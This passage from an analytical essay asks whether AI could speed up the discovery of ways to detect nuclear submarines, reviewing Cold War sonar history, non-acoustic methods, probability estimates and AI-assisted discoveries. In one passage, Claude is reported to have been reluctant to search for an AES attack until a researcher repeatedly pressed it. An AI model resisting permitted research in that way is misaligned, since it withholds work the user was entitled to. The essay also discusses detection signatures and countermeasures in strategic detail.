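The clearest case of a new effect is the deep sound channel. Sound travels more slowly in colder water and faster under higher pressure. In much of the ocean, these influences balance about a kilometre down, where sound is slowest. Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly, so a low-frequency sound near that depth keeps bending back and can cross an ocean without touching the surface or the seabed. The geophysicist Maurice Ewing predicted this and confirmed it in 1944 by picking up small explosions more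 than a thousand kilometres away.

The US Navy used the channel for the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of seabed hydrophones cabled to shore. Operators split the sound into narrow frequency bands and recorded each over time, so that a steady tone built up while random noise averaged out. Mendenhall reports that by 1958 the network covered the whole American east coast, Hawaii and part of the Pacific coast. By 1965 it also covered the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and by the 1970s it had more than 20 installations.

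The Navy was also lucky in its target. The nuclear submarines whose continuous noise had surprised the Navy in early exercises had machinery that worked best at a constant speed, as Norman Friedman explains in Medcalf, Mansted and colleagues (2020), *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent*. They therefore produced the steady tones that SOSUS detected best.

The advantage faded in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union bought precision milling machines from Japan and Norway and used them to make quieter propellers. In 1989 a panel of experts told Congress that better passive sonar was "not the answer" to the newest Soviet boats, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stealthy Soviet Subs Have US Detection Experts Scurrying*. SOSUS never worked reliably against American submarines, which were much quieter than Soviet ones. Parts of it still operate, but The Strategist reports that they need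 substantial modernisation to detect today's submarines.

### Methods that came to little

Radar satellites have long fallen short of hopes that they would expose submarines. In 1978 the American satellite Seasat returned images that showed the wakes of ships and the surface traces of internal waves, and many people hoped or feared that radar would soon reveal submarines too. Mendenhall reports that a Russian official predicted in 1992 that radar and optical sensors in space would expose submarines within five to ten years. More than 30 years later, no navy is known to have such a system. Friedman writes that surface wakes become very hard to detect once a submarine is deeper than about 60 metres.

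In 2011 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for finding submarines in shallow water and awarded three small contracts, perhaps for sensors that respond to the separation of sodium and chlorine ions in a submarine's wake. Friedman found no further news of the programme and infers that it failed, since DARPA usually publicises its successes. A later DARPA programme funded research on whether snapping shrimp, black sea bass and goliath groupers react detectably to passing vessels.

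Quantum radar shows that a real physical effect can be nearly useless for detection. The radar would create pairs of linked microwave photons, send out one of each pair and compare whatever returns with the one it kept. In theory this is equivalent to at most a fourfold increase in signal. Because a radar's range grows only with the fourth root of its signal, the range would increase by at most about 40%. The advantage also exists only when the transmitted signal is extremely weak, and an ordinary radar can match it by transmitting more power. A Chinese state company announced a quantum radar with a range of 100 kilometres in 2016, but in 2019 the US Defense Science Board concluded that quantum radar would not improve American capabilities.

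Predictions of no breakthrough in submarine detection have held up better than predictions of one. McConnell (1985), in *New Soviet Methods for Antisubmarine Warfare?*, examined the worry that the Soviet Union might soon find a new way to detect submarines. Stefanick (1988), in *The Nonacoustic Detection of Submarines*, judged that effective non-acoustic systems were unlikely to emerge soon, and that judgement has held for 38 years. In 2015 Bryan Clark warned that new non-acoustic techniques were emerging, as CSBA's *Navy Cites Breakthrough Acoustic Submarine Technology* reports.

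### The CIA's 1972 survey

In September 1972 CIA analysts completed *Soviet Antisubmarine Warfare: Current Capabilities and Priorities*, whose date and official summary appear in the CIA's *Soviet Navy Intelligence and Analysis During the Cold War*. They thought the Soviet navy had probably realised by the mid-1960s that its conventional forces could not deal with American missile submarines. An annex went through the less conventional methods the navy might try, which makes it possible to follow a whole list of ideas instead of picking the memorable ones.

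The agency declassified the report in 2017 with many passages blacked out. Hambling (2017) and Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) describe what remains. The second column of the table draws mainly on Friedman's review and on CSIS's *Non acoustic submarine detection*.

| Method in the 1972 survey | How it has fared |
|---|---|
| Magnetism of the hull | The only non-acoustic detector in Western service, and only at short range |
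| Radar reflections from the disturbed surface | Can work against shallow, fast submarines |
| Antineutrinos from the reactor | No known working detector; thousands of tonnes would be needed |
| Radioactive traces in the wake | The Soviet navy reportedly detected its own boats; no significant improvement since |
| Zinc, nickel and hydrogen in the wake | Detectable in principle, but the sensor has to be in the wake |
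| Warm water in the wake | Experimenters have observed a trace at the surface, too weak for tracking |
| Wake noise at about 5 hertz | No publicly known system relies on it |

None of these methods has made the open ocean transparent in 54 years, and the list has changed little. In 2016, British Pugwash, an arms control group, picked blue-green lasers, antineutrinos and satellite detection of wakes as promising signals, according to The Strategist. Two of the three were already in the CIA annex.

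The closest to a success is a Soviet system called SOKS, which follows a submarine's wake by measuring several properties of the water. It first appeared on a submarine in 1969, and Hambling reports that every new generation of Soviet and Russian attack submarines has carried later versions. The CIA analysts thought a sensor measuring how warm water bends light could in theory detect a wake several hours old. The Soviet Union later claimed that its submarine K-147 had followed an American missile submarine for six days without using sonar.

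If the claim is true, the wake can be used to follow a submarine at close range, but finding one is much harder. A wake that lasted three hours behind a boat moving at 5 metres a second would be 54 kilometres long. It would be far easier to come across than the hull, but the searcher would still have to cross it at the right depth somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

### Estimating the chance of a breakthrough

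The simplest way to turn this record into a probability is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. It starts by treating every possible success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusts for what happened. After *s* successes in *n* periods, the chance of a success in the next period is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

No decisive new effect for finding submarines has become publicly known in the roughly seven decades since SOSUS entered service. Laplace's rule of succession, with no successes in seven decades, gives a 1/9 chance, or about 11%, of one in the next decade.

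Suppose AI packs several decades of research into one. If there has been no success in *n* decades, the chance of at least one in the next *m* decades' worth of research is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Five decades of research done in one decade would give 5/13, or about 38%. A century of research done in a decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely if AI keeps scaling, would give 10/18, or about 56%.

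These figures depend heavily on choices that the record cannot settle.

| Assumption | Next decade at the old pace | Next decade with five decades of research |
|---|---|---|
| No success in seven decades | 11% | 38% |
| Start a decade earlier and count the sound channel: one success in eight | 20% | 60% |
| Count all new methods against submarines since 1915: successes in three of eleven decades | 31% | 79% |
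| No visible success in seven decades, but half of all successes would have stayed secret | 22% | 57% |
| No success in seven decades, and an even chance beforehand that no usable effect exists | 1% | 4% |

The first row starts counting just after the last success, which makes the record look worse for searchers than a longer period would. The third row makes the record look too good because it also counts new instruments. Sonar and radar are good evidence that engineers keep improving sensors, but much weaker evidence that submarines have an unnoticed signature.

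The last row differs most because it allows for a success rate of exactly zero, which Laplace's starting point effectively rules out. If no usable effect exists, seven empty decades are certain. If one may exist and every success rate is equally likely, the chance of seven empty decades is one in eight. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability that there is anything to find at about 11%, and multiply the first row by that. Physical limits on most submarine signals are a good reason to give this row considerable weight, but not to rely on it completely, because they are loosest for the wake.

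All the figures in the right-hand column also assume that discoveries come from research time. Pimpale expects experiments to limit how much AI can speed up research, which is an example of Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If sea trials that AI cannot speed up make up a third of the work, the whole job can go at most three times as fast, and the 38% in the first row falls to 27%. If they make up half, it falls to 20%.

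The figure could also be higher. Much of the money for non-acoustic detection came during the Cold War, so seven calendar decades may contain only four decades of serious work. Four decades without a decisive new method would give 17% at the old pace and 50% with five decades of research. Ideas that failed in the 1970s for lack of computing power might also work now. But researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first, so the remaining ones are probably worse than average.

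These percentages are estimates only of the chance that someone would find a decisive new effect. The chance that deterrence would fail because of it is lower.

### Survivors and secrets

Lists of discoveries overrepresent successes because failures leave less evidence. Radar is famous, but few people remember the concrete mirrors that Britain built on its coast in the 1920s and 1930s to focus the sound of approaching aircraft. The 1972 survey is useful because CIA analysts listed the methods before anyone knew how they would turn out, though it includes only ideas that someone had already thought of.

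Secrecy hides some successes. The US Navy did not acknowledge the purpose of SOSUS until 1991, so someone counting decisive methods from published sources in 1965 would have missed the most important one at sea. The blacked-out pages of the CIA report may conceal another such success.

The behaviour of people with access to secrets is some evidence against this. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, expected anti-submarine research to keep emphasising sound, "given the governing laws of physics", even though quieter foreign submarines had prompted interest in other methods. The United States is also building missile submarines that it plans to operate until late in the century, which would be a strange choice if its navy knew how to find them. These plans are weaker evidence about other countries' submarines, because the United States also built missile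 submarines confidently while SOSUS was detecting Soviet ones, knowing that its own were quieter.

### When experts called something impossible

Experts' past verdicts also bear on how far to trust the mature-physics argument. The best known is Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine." In the experiments behind it, physicists fired protons at light atoms. Some collisions released a good deal of energy, but nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than it produced.

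Rutherford was right about protons fired at a target. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Szilard saw that if each neutron released two more, the reaction would sustain itself. Nobody knew of a nucleus that would release neutrons in this way until after the discovery of fission in December 1938. No law that Rutherford knew ruled out such a reaction, and measurements of atomic masses had already shown that nuclei held the energy.

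Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, made a similar mistake in 1943 when he doubted reports of a large German rocket. He assumed it would use solid fuel, but the V-2 used liquid fuel. Both men ruled out one method and concluded that no method would work.

Other judgments that something was impossible were right. In 1935 the British Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio scientist, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft's crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it would need an impractically large amount of power, but noted that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. This assessment led directly to British radar. The JASON scientists were also right about Weber's crystals, and their proofs applied to nearly any detector, not just one design.

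Rutherford's error is therefore a good reason to doubt the argument that nobody could find submarines because every known sensor fails, but a poor reason to doubt a limit that applies to any sensor, such as the number of neutrinos a reactor emits. Nobody has counted how often experts are wrong when they make each kind of argument, so we can't estimate an error rate from these anecdotes.

### The record for each kind of discovery

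No method in the first table came from a new law of physics. The nearest case is radioactivity. In September 1949, 53 years after Becquerel discovered it, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, which Moscow had kept secret. The debris came from a bomb that had already exploded. This record is consistent with Carroll's argument that new laws are now very unlikely to have practical uses.

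The deep sound channel is the one clear success among new effects, and it is better evidence for the unknown-unknowns argument than Rutherford's remark. Ewing worked it out from known physics, the Navy had a network using it in about a decade, and the advantage lasted about 30 years. A superintelligence could probably make this kind of discovery much faster, because Ewing's reasoning came before the experiment. However, the channel made loud noises audible farther away and could not have exposed a submarine that was already quiet.

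The other five methods came from new instruments, which have the strongest record of any kind of discovery. They succeeded where a strong signal already existed and nothing had been built to detect it. An aircraft reflects plenty of radio energy in an otherwise empty sky, and a missile silo is easy to photograph from above. A slow submarine at 100 metres gives off no comparably strong signal except sound, which navies have listened for over the past century.

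New inference helped make SOSUS work, but no method on the list relied on it alone. The list covers only physical sensing, though, so it leaves out code-breaking, which let the Allies read German orders and find submarines during the Second World War. Friedman thinks successful code-breaking could again reveal where a missile submarine is and where it is going. Missile submarines on patrol almost never transmit, so the useful messages would be those between bases and headquarters ashore. Friedman suggests governments could send these through buried cables, which are much harder to intercept than radio.

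## Whether new sensing physics could be discovered and tested unseen

As SOSUS showed, a state can run a decisive detection system for decades without admitting it. A superintelligence might also shorten the time from first idea to working system, which would give rivals less chance to notice. How much shorter depends on which steps require only thinking and which need ships, instruments and submarines.

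A new way to detect submarines would probably pass through eight stages.

| Stage | What reasoning can replace | What needs the physical world | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Nearly everything | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Simulation | Nearly everything | Measurements to check the model of the sea | Almost nothing |
| Search of stored data | The analysis | Recordings that someone has already made | Almost nothing |
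| Laboratory test | The choice and design of experiments | Apparatus, materials, time | Purchases and recruitment |
| Sea trial against one's own submarines | The plan and the analysis | Ships, instruments, a submarine, weather | Ship movements, equipment in the water |
| Check against a rival's submarines | Guesses about how they differ | Contact with the boats themselves | Unusual activity near its bases and patrol areas |
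| Production | Design and planning | Factories, launches, installation | Nearly everything, unless the product is software |
| Reliance in a crisis | Estimates of the error rate | A leader willing to act | Military preparations |

Software could get through these stages much faster and more secretly than hardware. A better algorithm for sonar or satellite data that a navy already collects needs no factory and little laboratory work, while a new sensor has to go through every stage.

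### Results that a computer can check

Most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fast, according to *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Mathematics is the extreme case, because a proof settles a claim without any physical experiment, as King points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step. In 2026 AI systems settled the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed, and the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

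Code-breaking can be just as easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published it.

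A second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, took much longer to check. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They could not test it by running it, because that would require encrypting 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) chosen messages.

Claude was at first reluctant to look for an AES attack because it thought nothing easy was left to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. It found one after a researcher repeatedly told it to search for new ideas. Experts who say that everyone has already looked for new submarine signatures could be wrong in the same way. But the new attack is only 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best one and remains completely impractical, so decades of scrutiny had missed something, though not much that was useful.

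Generous and colleagues count finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are easy to check. But a proposed detection method is more like the AES attack than the HAWK one, because nobody can run it from start to finish on the real target.

### Results that need a laboratory

The best recent example of finding something unexpected in stored data comes from biology. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the telltale DNA repeats by reading the sequence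 directly.

In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did, because finding out takes laboratory work. The discovery's independence is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying.

Similarly, an AI system might take only a day to find a strange pattern in twenty years of ocean measurements, but a navy would still have to find out whether submarines caused it.

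Protein design shows how long physical testing can take even when everything goes well. Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 different targets in sessions of 24 to 48 hours, but testing the designs in a laboratory took weeks. Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, including at least one for each of 14 targets. That success rate of about 27% is roughly double the usual one, but nearly three-quarters of the designs failed even after Claude had screened them by computer. Because no navy could run 1,320 sea trials side by side, as a laboratory can with protein tests, it would need a much better way to screen designs in advance than biologists have.

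AI agents can also operate some equipment themselves. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), from the University of Maryland, presents six case studies. In one, an agent set up a working spectrometer to a precision of about one hertz. In another, an agent's design for controlling a quantum device improved performance more than tenfold, but only in simulation.

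### AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors

The closest published case of AI inventing a new kind of physical instrument involves detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these waves in 2015, bounces laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measures changes in their length smaller than the width of a proton.

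Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better ways to arrange the lasers, mirrors and beam splitters (mirrors that let part of the light through). Ten parts allow more than 100 million arrangements, so the researchers built a grid of parts in which a program can effectively remove any mirror by making it transparent. The program could then search for arrangements by adjusting a few hundred numbers. Starting from thousands of initial settings, it calculated each design's sensitivity with a standard simulator and kept the improvements. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

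The program found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, even after the researchers tuned Voyager's settings. The largest gains in sensitivity ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 times, depending on the kind of event. Gravitational waves fade only in proportion to distance, so a detector 4.1 times as sensitive covers about 69 times the volume of space. The same gain in a magnetometer would let it detect a submarine only 1.6 times as far away, and only if the sensor's own noise limited its range.

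In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari gives a more modest figure for LIGO as it was built, saying that the AI's insights would have made it 10 to 15% more sensitive all along. One design added a three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the sensor. After months of study, the researchers concluded that the ring probably relied on a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. This is good evidence for the Los Alamos argument that AI can connect ideas that human specialists have left separate.

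The search also produced designs that worked only in the simulator. When the researchers calculated sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the program placed narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. Several simplified designs had far too much thermal noise, which the main comparison had left out, and the researchers had to optimise them again with longer spaces between the mirrors. A program that designed submarine detectors would exploit gaps in its model of the ocean in the same way.

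Nobody has built any of these detectors. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that physicists were still discussing the design and location of the next generation. Designing detectors in simulation has meanwhile become much faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, which cut the time to reach a given sensitivity in their largest design from about 32 hours to less than four. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve the search method itself, and the resulting score for remaining design flaws was 55% lower than with the best conventional method. Both groups tested their designs only in simulators.

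AI has improved control of real detectors. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, software trained on simulated copies of LIGO quieted the mirrors at the Louisiana detector 30 to 100 times better than earlier methods, in a test lasting about an hour. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, reports that a neural network using a camera feed also kept the mirrors aligned at GEO 600, a detector in Germany. In both cases the instrument already existed, so the engineers only had to install software.

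Experimenters have built one AI-designed experiment in a related field. Mario Krenn's group used a program to look for new ways to entangle photons, that is, to put them into a shared quantum state. The program proposed a layout so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at Nanjing University built the design in December 2024 and that it worked.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Krenn gave two crystals to one of his earlier programs, expecting each crystal to produce one pair of photons, and the program found a more complex entangled state than he thought possible with those resources. It had used a technique of the physicist Leonard Mandel that nobody had connected with entanglement. The program contained only rules for how each standard optical part affects light, so the result was a surprising consequence of known physics. This is stronger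 evidence for the unknown-unknowns argument than a new detector layout, because known laws leave the most room for discoveries of this kind.

Krenn and colleagues name three conditions for such a search to succeed: a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clearly defined goal. Submarine detection has enough possible designs and probably a clear enough goal. Simulators are adequate for magnetism and some acoustics, where the basic equations are simple, but not for the wake, where turbulence, chemistry and marine life all matter. A search by simulation is therefore least reliable for the wake, which is where an unnoticed signature is most likely to be.

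### How far experiments limit the speed-up

Amdahl's law puts a number on how much experiments hold back faster thinking. If experiments take a fraction *f* of the original time and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

| Share of the time that experiments take | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
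|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 7 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If a ten-year project consisted of eight years of thinking and two years of sea trials, thinking ten times faster would shorten it to 2.8 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would not shorten it below two years.

The formula treats the experiments as fixed, but a better scientist would need fewer of them. King helped build Adam, a robot that studied yeast in the 2000s and chose experiments to best distinguish between its hypotheses. If every trial could rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten trials would be enough to choose among about a thousand. A superintelligence could also use many kinds of instrument in one trial and test dozens of ideas on the same passing submarine.

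Some delays would remain. Background noise in places such as the South China Sea changes greatly with the seasons, so a navy would have to wait for both winter and summer to learn whether a method works there all year. It could test in both hemispheres at once to cover both seasons, but the water would differ in other ways. Running more trials at once also takes more ships and submarines, and navies have few SSBNs to spare.

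The limit is much looser for stored data. If a navy has the recordings and knows where some of the submarines were, experiments might take only a few per cent of the time, so a 20-fold or even 100-fold speed-up is plausible.

### Testing on one's own submarines and on a rival's

A navy's own submarine is an excellent test target. Its crew can follow a chosen course and depth and record everything its machinery does, and analysts can later learn exactly where it was.

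A rival's submarines may differ from the searcher's own in hull, reactor, coatings and operation. The Soviet Alfa class had titanium hulls, for example, so a navy that had tested its magnetic detectors only against steel hulls would have overestimated how well they could detect an Alfa. A less familiar method, such as detecting how a hull disturbs plankton, could depend on details that the searcher does not know to check.

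The searcher would also struggle to count its misses. An attack on ten submarines would require a method that misses no more than about one in 200. To show that with 95% confidence, a navy would need about 600 independent searches without a miss. It might manage that over several years by searching for its own boats, but it would seldom learn when it had missed a rival's. Satellite photographs of ports show roughly how many submarines are away, but if seven are away and the method detects seven contacts, one contact could still be a whale or a foreign attack submarine.

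King observes that science is easier for AI than warfare because "nature is honest" and doesn't try to mislead the experimenter. In a trial with its own submarine, a navy faces only nature and a cooperative crew, but a rival also tries to mislead it and may save its best methods for wartime. The navy can therefore verify the ocean part of a discovery much more easily than the part that depends on the rival's behaviour.

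Winter-Levy raises the same difficulty about cyberattacks on the networks that control nuclear weapons. An attacker can't test them on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war, so it has to build a model that is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the target. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this problem affects every part of a disarming strike. A state can test whether it can find one submarine, but it can't rehearse attacks on all of them at once.

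### What a rival could notice

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the danger of a hidden advance seriously. Winter-Levy said that if AI suddenly let the United States get much more out of intelligence it already collects, the change could be "relatively invisible" to other countries. They might not know they had anything to respond to. Filling the ocean with sensors, by contrast, would be visible and would give them time to respond.

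A navy that already has seabed hydrophones and access to radar satellites could install a better algorithm overnight without changing anything in the water or in orbit. The algorithm could run on live data as well as archived data, so it might show where submarines are now and not only where they used to be.

A hidden advance of this sort has to come from measurements that existing sensors make. Those measurements may contain information that no one has noticed, as the DNA databases apparently did. But the most doubtful signatures, such as chemical traces and small currents deep in a wake, mostly fade before they reach sensors installed for other purposes. To exploit them, a navy would have to put new instruments in the sea, which others could find.

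Rivals can also detect secret research indirectly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Insiders can also leak the secret. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, and naval historians often say his information helped convince the Soviet navy that its submarines were too noisy. Staffing a project mostly with AI agents might reduce this risk because fewer people would need to know the secret, but some risk would remain because sea trials need crews.

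Pimpale thinks a state with such an advantage would have to choose between hiding it and announcing it. Hiding it prevents countermeasures, but the plan fails if a spy reveals the advantage. Announcing it might persuade a rival to give way without a war, but would also prompt the rival to start developing countermeasures.

Each trial of a new detection method makes its owner more confident in it but also gives others another chance to notice. An algorithm that runs on old data is the easiest advance to keep secret, and also the one a government is most likely to adopt without a proper trial at sea. The government could test it against a rival's submarines by sending ships to the locations it predicts, but a submarine crew that keeps meeting hostile ships will suspect that something has changed.

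### Relying on the method in a crisis

A leader who used the method in a first strike would be staking the country's survival on it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might well doubt it, since certainty would require the system to have overcome every countermeasure, and nobody could have tested that in advance. Winter-Levy adds that testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy change more slowly than technology, especially when a mistake would be catastrophic.

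Trusting a method that nobody understood would be harder still. Adhikari's team took months to understand one detector design, with no deadline and no enemy. Klimesch and Krenn, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, argue that physicists will need new analysis tools to understand unconventional designs that AI discovers. A president in a crisis might have only hours to decide whether to believe an unfamiliar method that advisers might be unable to explain.

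Doubt would not always lead to restraint. Winter-Levy describes damage limitation, a long-standing strand of American policy which holds that losing 20 cities is far worse than losing two, so destroying most of an enemy's weapons is worthwhile even if some survive. A leader who held this view and thought nuclear war was about to start anyway might attack using a method that found most of the submarines, without waiting for proof that it found them all.

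## How quickly hidden forces could answer a new detection method

A new detection method helps its owner only until the other side finds a way around it. How long that takes depends on two delays. One runs from the discovery to a working detection system, and the other from the moment the hiding side learns of the method to the moment it has an effective reply. Suppose the finder needs *F* years to build the system, and the hider learns of the method *L* years after the discovery and then needs *H* years to reply. The hidden force is then vulnerable for

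*L* + *H* − *F*

years. A negative result means that the reply is ready first and the finder never gets an opening.

Pimpale expects a working detection system within two to four years of a large enough AI lead, but thinks a new submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did nearly all the design work. If the hider learned of the method immediately and could respond only by building a new submarine, the opening would last one to five years. If the hider learned of it only when the system entered service, *L* would equal *F*, and the opening would last five to seven years however fast the finder had worked.

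Replacing a whole fleet takes even longer. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class SSBNs, and at one a year the last would arrive 11 years after the first. A navy that could respond only by building new submarines would be in serious trouble, but it has quicker options for most known signatures.

### Replies that take days, years or a new submarine

The timings in the table are rough, and a shortage of dry docks would lengthen those in the middle column.

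| Signature | Days or weeks | Months to a few years | New class of submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery sound | Slow down, switch off noisy equipment | Repair worn parts, fit quieter propellers | Mount the whole engine plant on a flexible raft |
| Sonar echo | Hear the pulse and move away | Coat the hull, cancel part of the echo | Change the hull's shape |
| Magnetic field | Demagnetise the hull at a shore station | Add coils that cancel more of the field | Build the hull from non-magnetic metal |
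| Laser light | Go deeper, stay under cloud or ice | Shine decoy light at the satellite | Build a hull for greater depths |
| Surface wake | Slow down, go deeper | Jam the radar | Little to gain |
| Reactor neutrinos | Reduce reactor power, keep away from detectors | Nothing known | Give up nuclear propulsion |

Most of a submarine's machinery noise reaches the sea as vibration through the hull. In the early 1960s the US Navy reduced it in the Thresher class by putting the engines on a raft with flexible mounts. This made the submarines bigger and a few knots slower, and required flexible pipes for high-pressure seawater. Navies can add some quieting to existing submarines. An article in the archive of the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners and their supporters, expressed concern that the Soviet Union was doing this to its older ones.

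Maintenance also affects how noisy a submarine is. USS Gurnard, an American attack submarine of the 1960s, was surprisingly noisy although it was well designed, because suppliers had delivered equipment with many small faults. Stefanick expects only small further gains from redesign, since making a boat quieter brings little benefit once it is much quieter than the ocean around it.

Hull coatings absorb part of a sonar pulse. A coating that cut the echo by 10 decibels would reduce the sonar's range by a factor of about 1.8 if sound spreads in all directions. Stefanick also describes systems that measure the incoming pulse and send out a wave that cancels part of the echo.

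Technicians demagnetise a submarine's hull by wrapping it in cables and passing strong currents through them. Coils inside the boat then cancel much of the remaining field. The field fades with the cube of distance, so the navy must cut it to an eighth to halve the range at which a given magnetometer can detect the submarine.

A submarine's quickest response is to go deeper. Even in clear water, 50 metres of extra depth weakens a returning laser pulse by a factor of 20, so a submarine could counter in a few minutes a laser satellite that took years to develop. But submarines receive their orders by very low-frequency radio, which reaches only the top ten or twenty metres of the sea. To receive them, a deep submarine has to trail a long wire or a buoy near the surface, which searchers can also look for.

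### American tracking of Soviet submarines

The longest opening on record for finding hidden nuclear forces lasted from the 1960s into the 1980s. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence had important successes against Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and that most scholars have greatly underestimated how vulnerable such forces are. They also stress how much the United States spent on this intelligence, according to a review from H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists.

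Early Soviet missiles had a short range. Rule (2013), in *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, quotes a Russian reference work on the long voyages that several classes of missile submarine, including the Yankee class of the late 1960s, had to make to reach their patrol areas. The voyages took them past American hydrophones, whose detections gave attack submarines a place to start looking. According to the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, this tracking depended on the Soviet submarines staying noisy and continuing to patrol the open sea, and on the Soviets not knowing how often the Americans followed them.

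All three conditions weakened, but at very different speeds. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes what American intelligence learned and when, and is the source for most of the middle column below.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | The Navy follows Yankee submarines on patrol | The spy John Walker begins selling American naval secrets |
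| 1973–1976 | Navy experts predict that the new Delta class will be quiet, and are wrong | Delta submarines can reach American targets from Soviet home waters |
| Late 1970s | Secret sources begin to show how Soviet admirals plan to fight | Exercises shift towards protecting missile submarines; the quieter Victor III attack submarine appears |
| 1981–1982 | Intelligence agencies accept that protecting missile submarines is the Soviet navy's first task | Missile submarines rely on defended home waters |
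| Mid-1980s | The Navy announces a strategy of threatening them there | The Akula attack submarine comes close to American levels of quietness |

The Soviet Union moved its missile submarines out of the open ocean about five years after the Yankee class began its patrols. The Delta class that made this possible was a modified Yankee with a longer-range missile, so the move did not require quieter boats. The missile had other obvious advantages, so it may not have been a response to American tracking.

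Quieting took much longer. Walker had been passing secrets for about ten years when the Victor III appeared, and for more than 15 when the Akula did. Even then, Soviet missile submarines remained louder than the best Soviet attack submarines. One reason was that the shipyards belonged to powerful ministries, which the navy could not order to do better work. The Soviet case suggests that *H* can exceed a decade for an engineering response, even with a well-placed spy.

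The Americans were slow to adapt too. In the 1970s, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy, worked out from Soviet writings that Moscow would keep its missile submarines in defended waters. Most admirals still expected the Soviet navy to attack Atlantic shipping, as the Germans had. According to Ford and Rosenberg, only the secret sources changed their minds, roughly eight years after the first Delta went to sea.

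Retreating to home waters did not make the Soviet submarines safe. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Satellites showed when submarines left port and returned, and underwater listening supplied most of the information in between. Tracking a submarine from port avoids having to search the open ocean for it. This is one admiral's recollection of one ocean, so it does not show that the Navy could have found the entire Soviet fleet, but it is good evidence that the retreat only partly protected the submarines.

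The US Navy kept its own submarines ahead in quietness partly because it had built SOSUS. Designers tested new boats against the network and then removed the sounds that it detected. Anyone who discovers a new signature will likewise learn that their own submarines may have it. If they start changing those submarines, a rival may notice and ask why.

### Why home waters favour the hider

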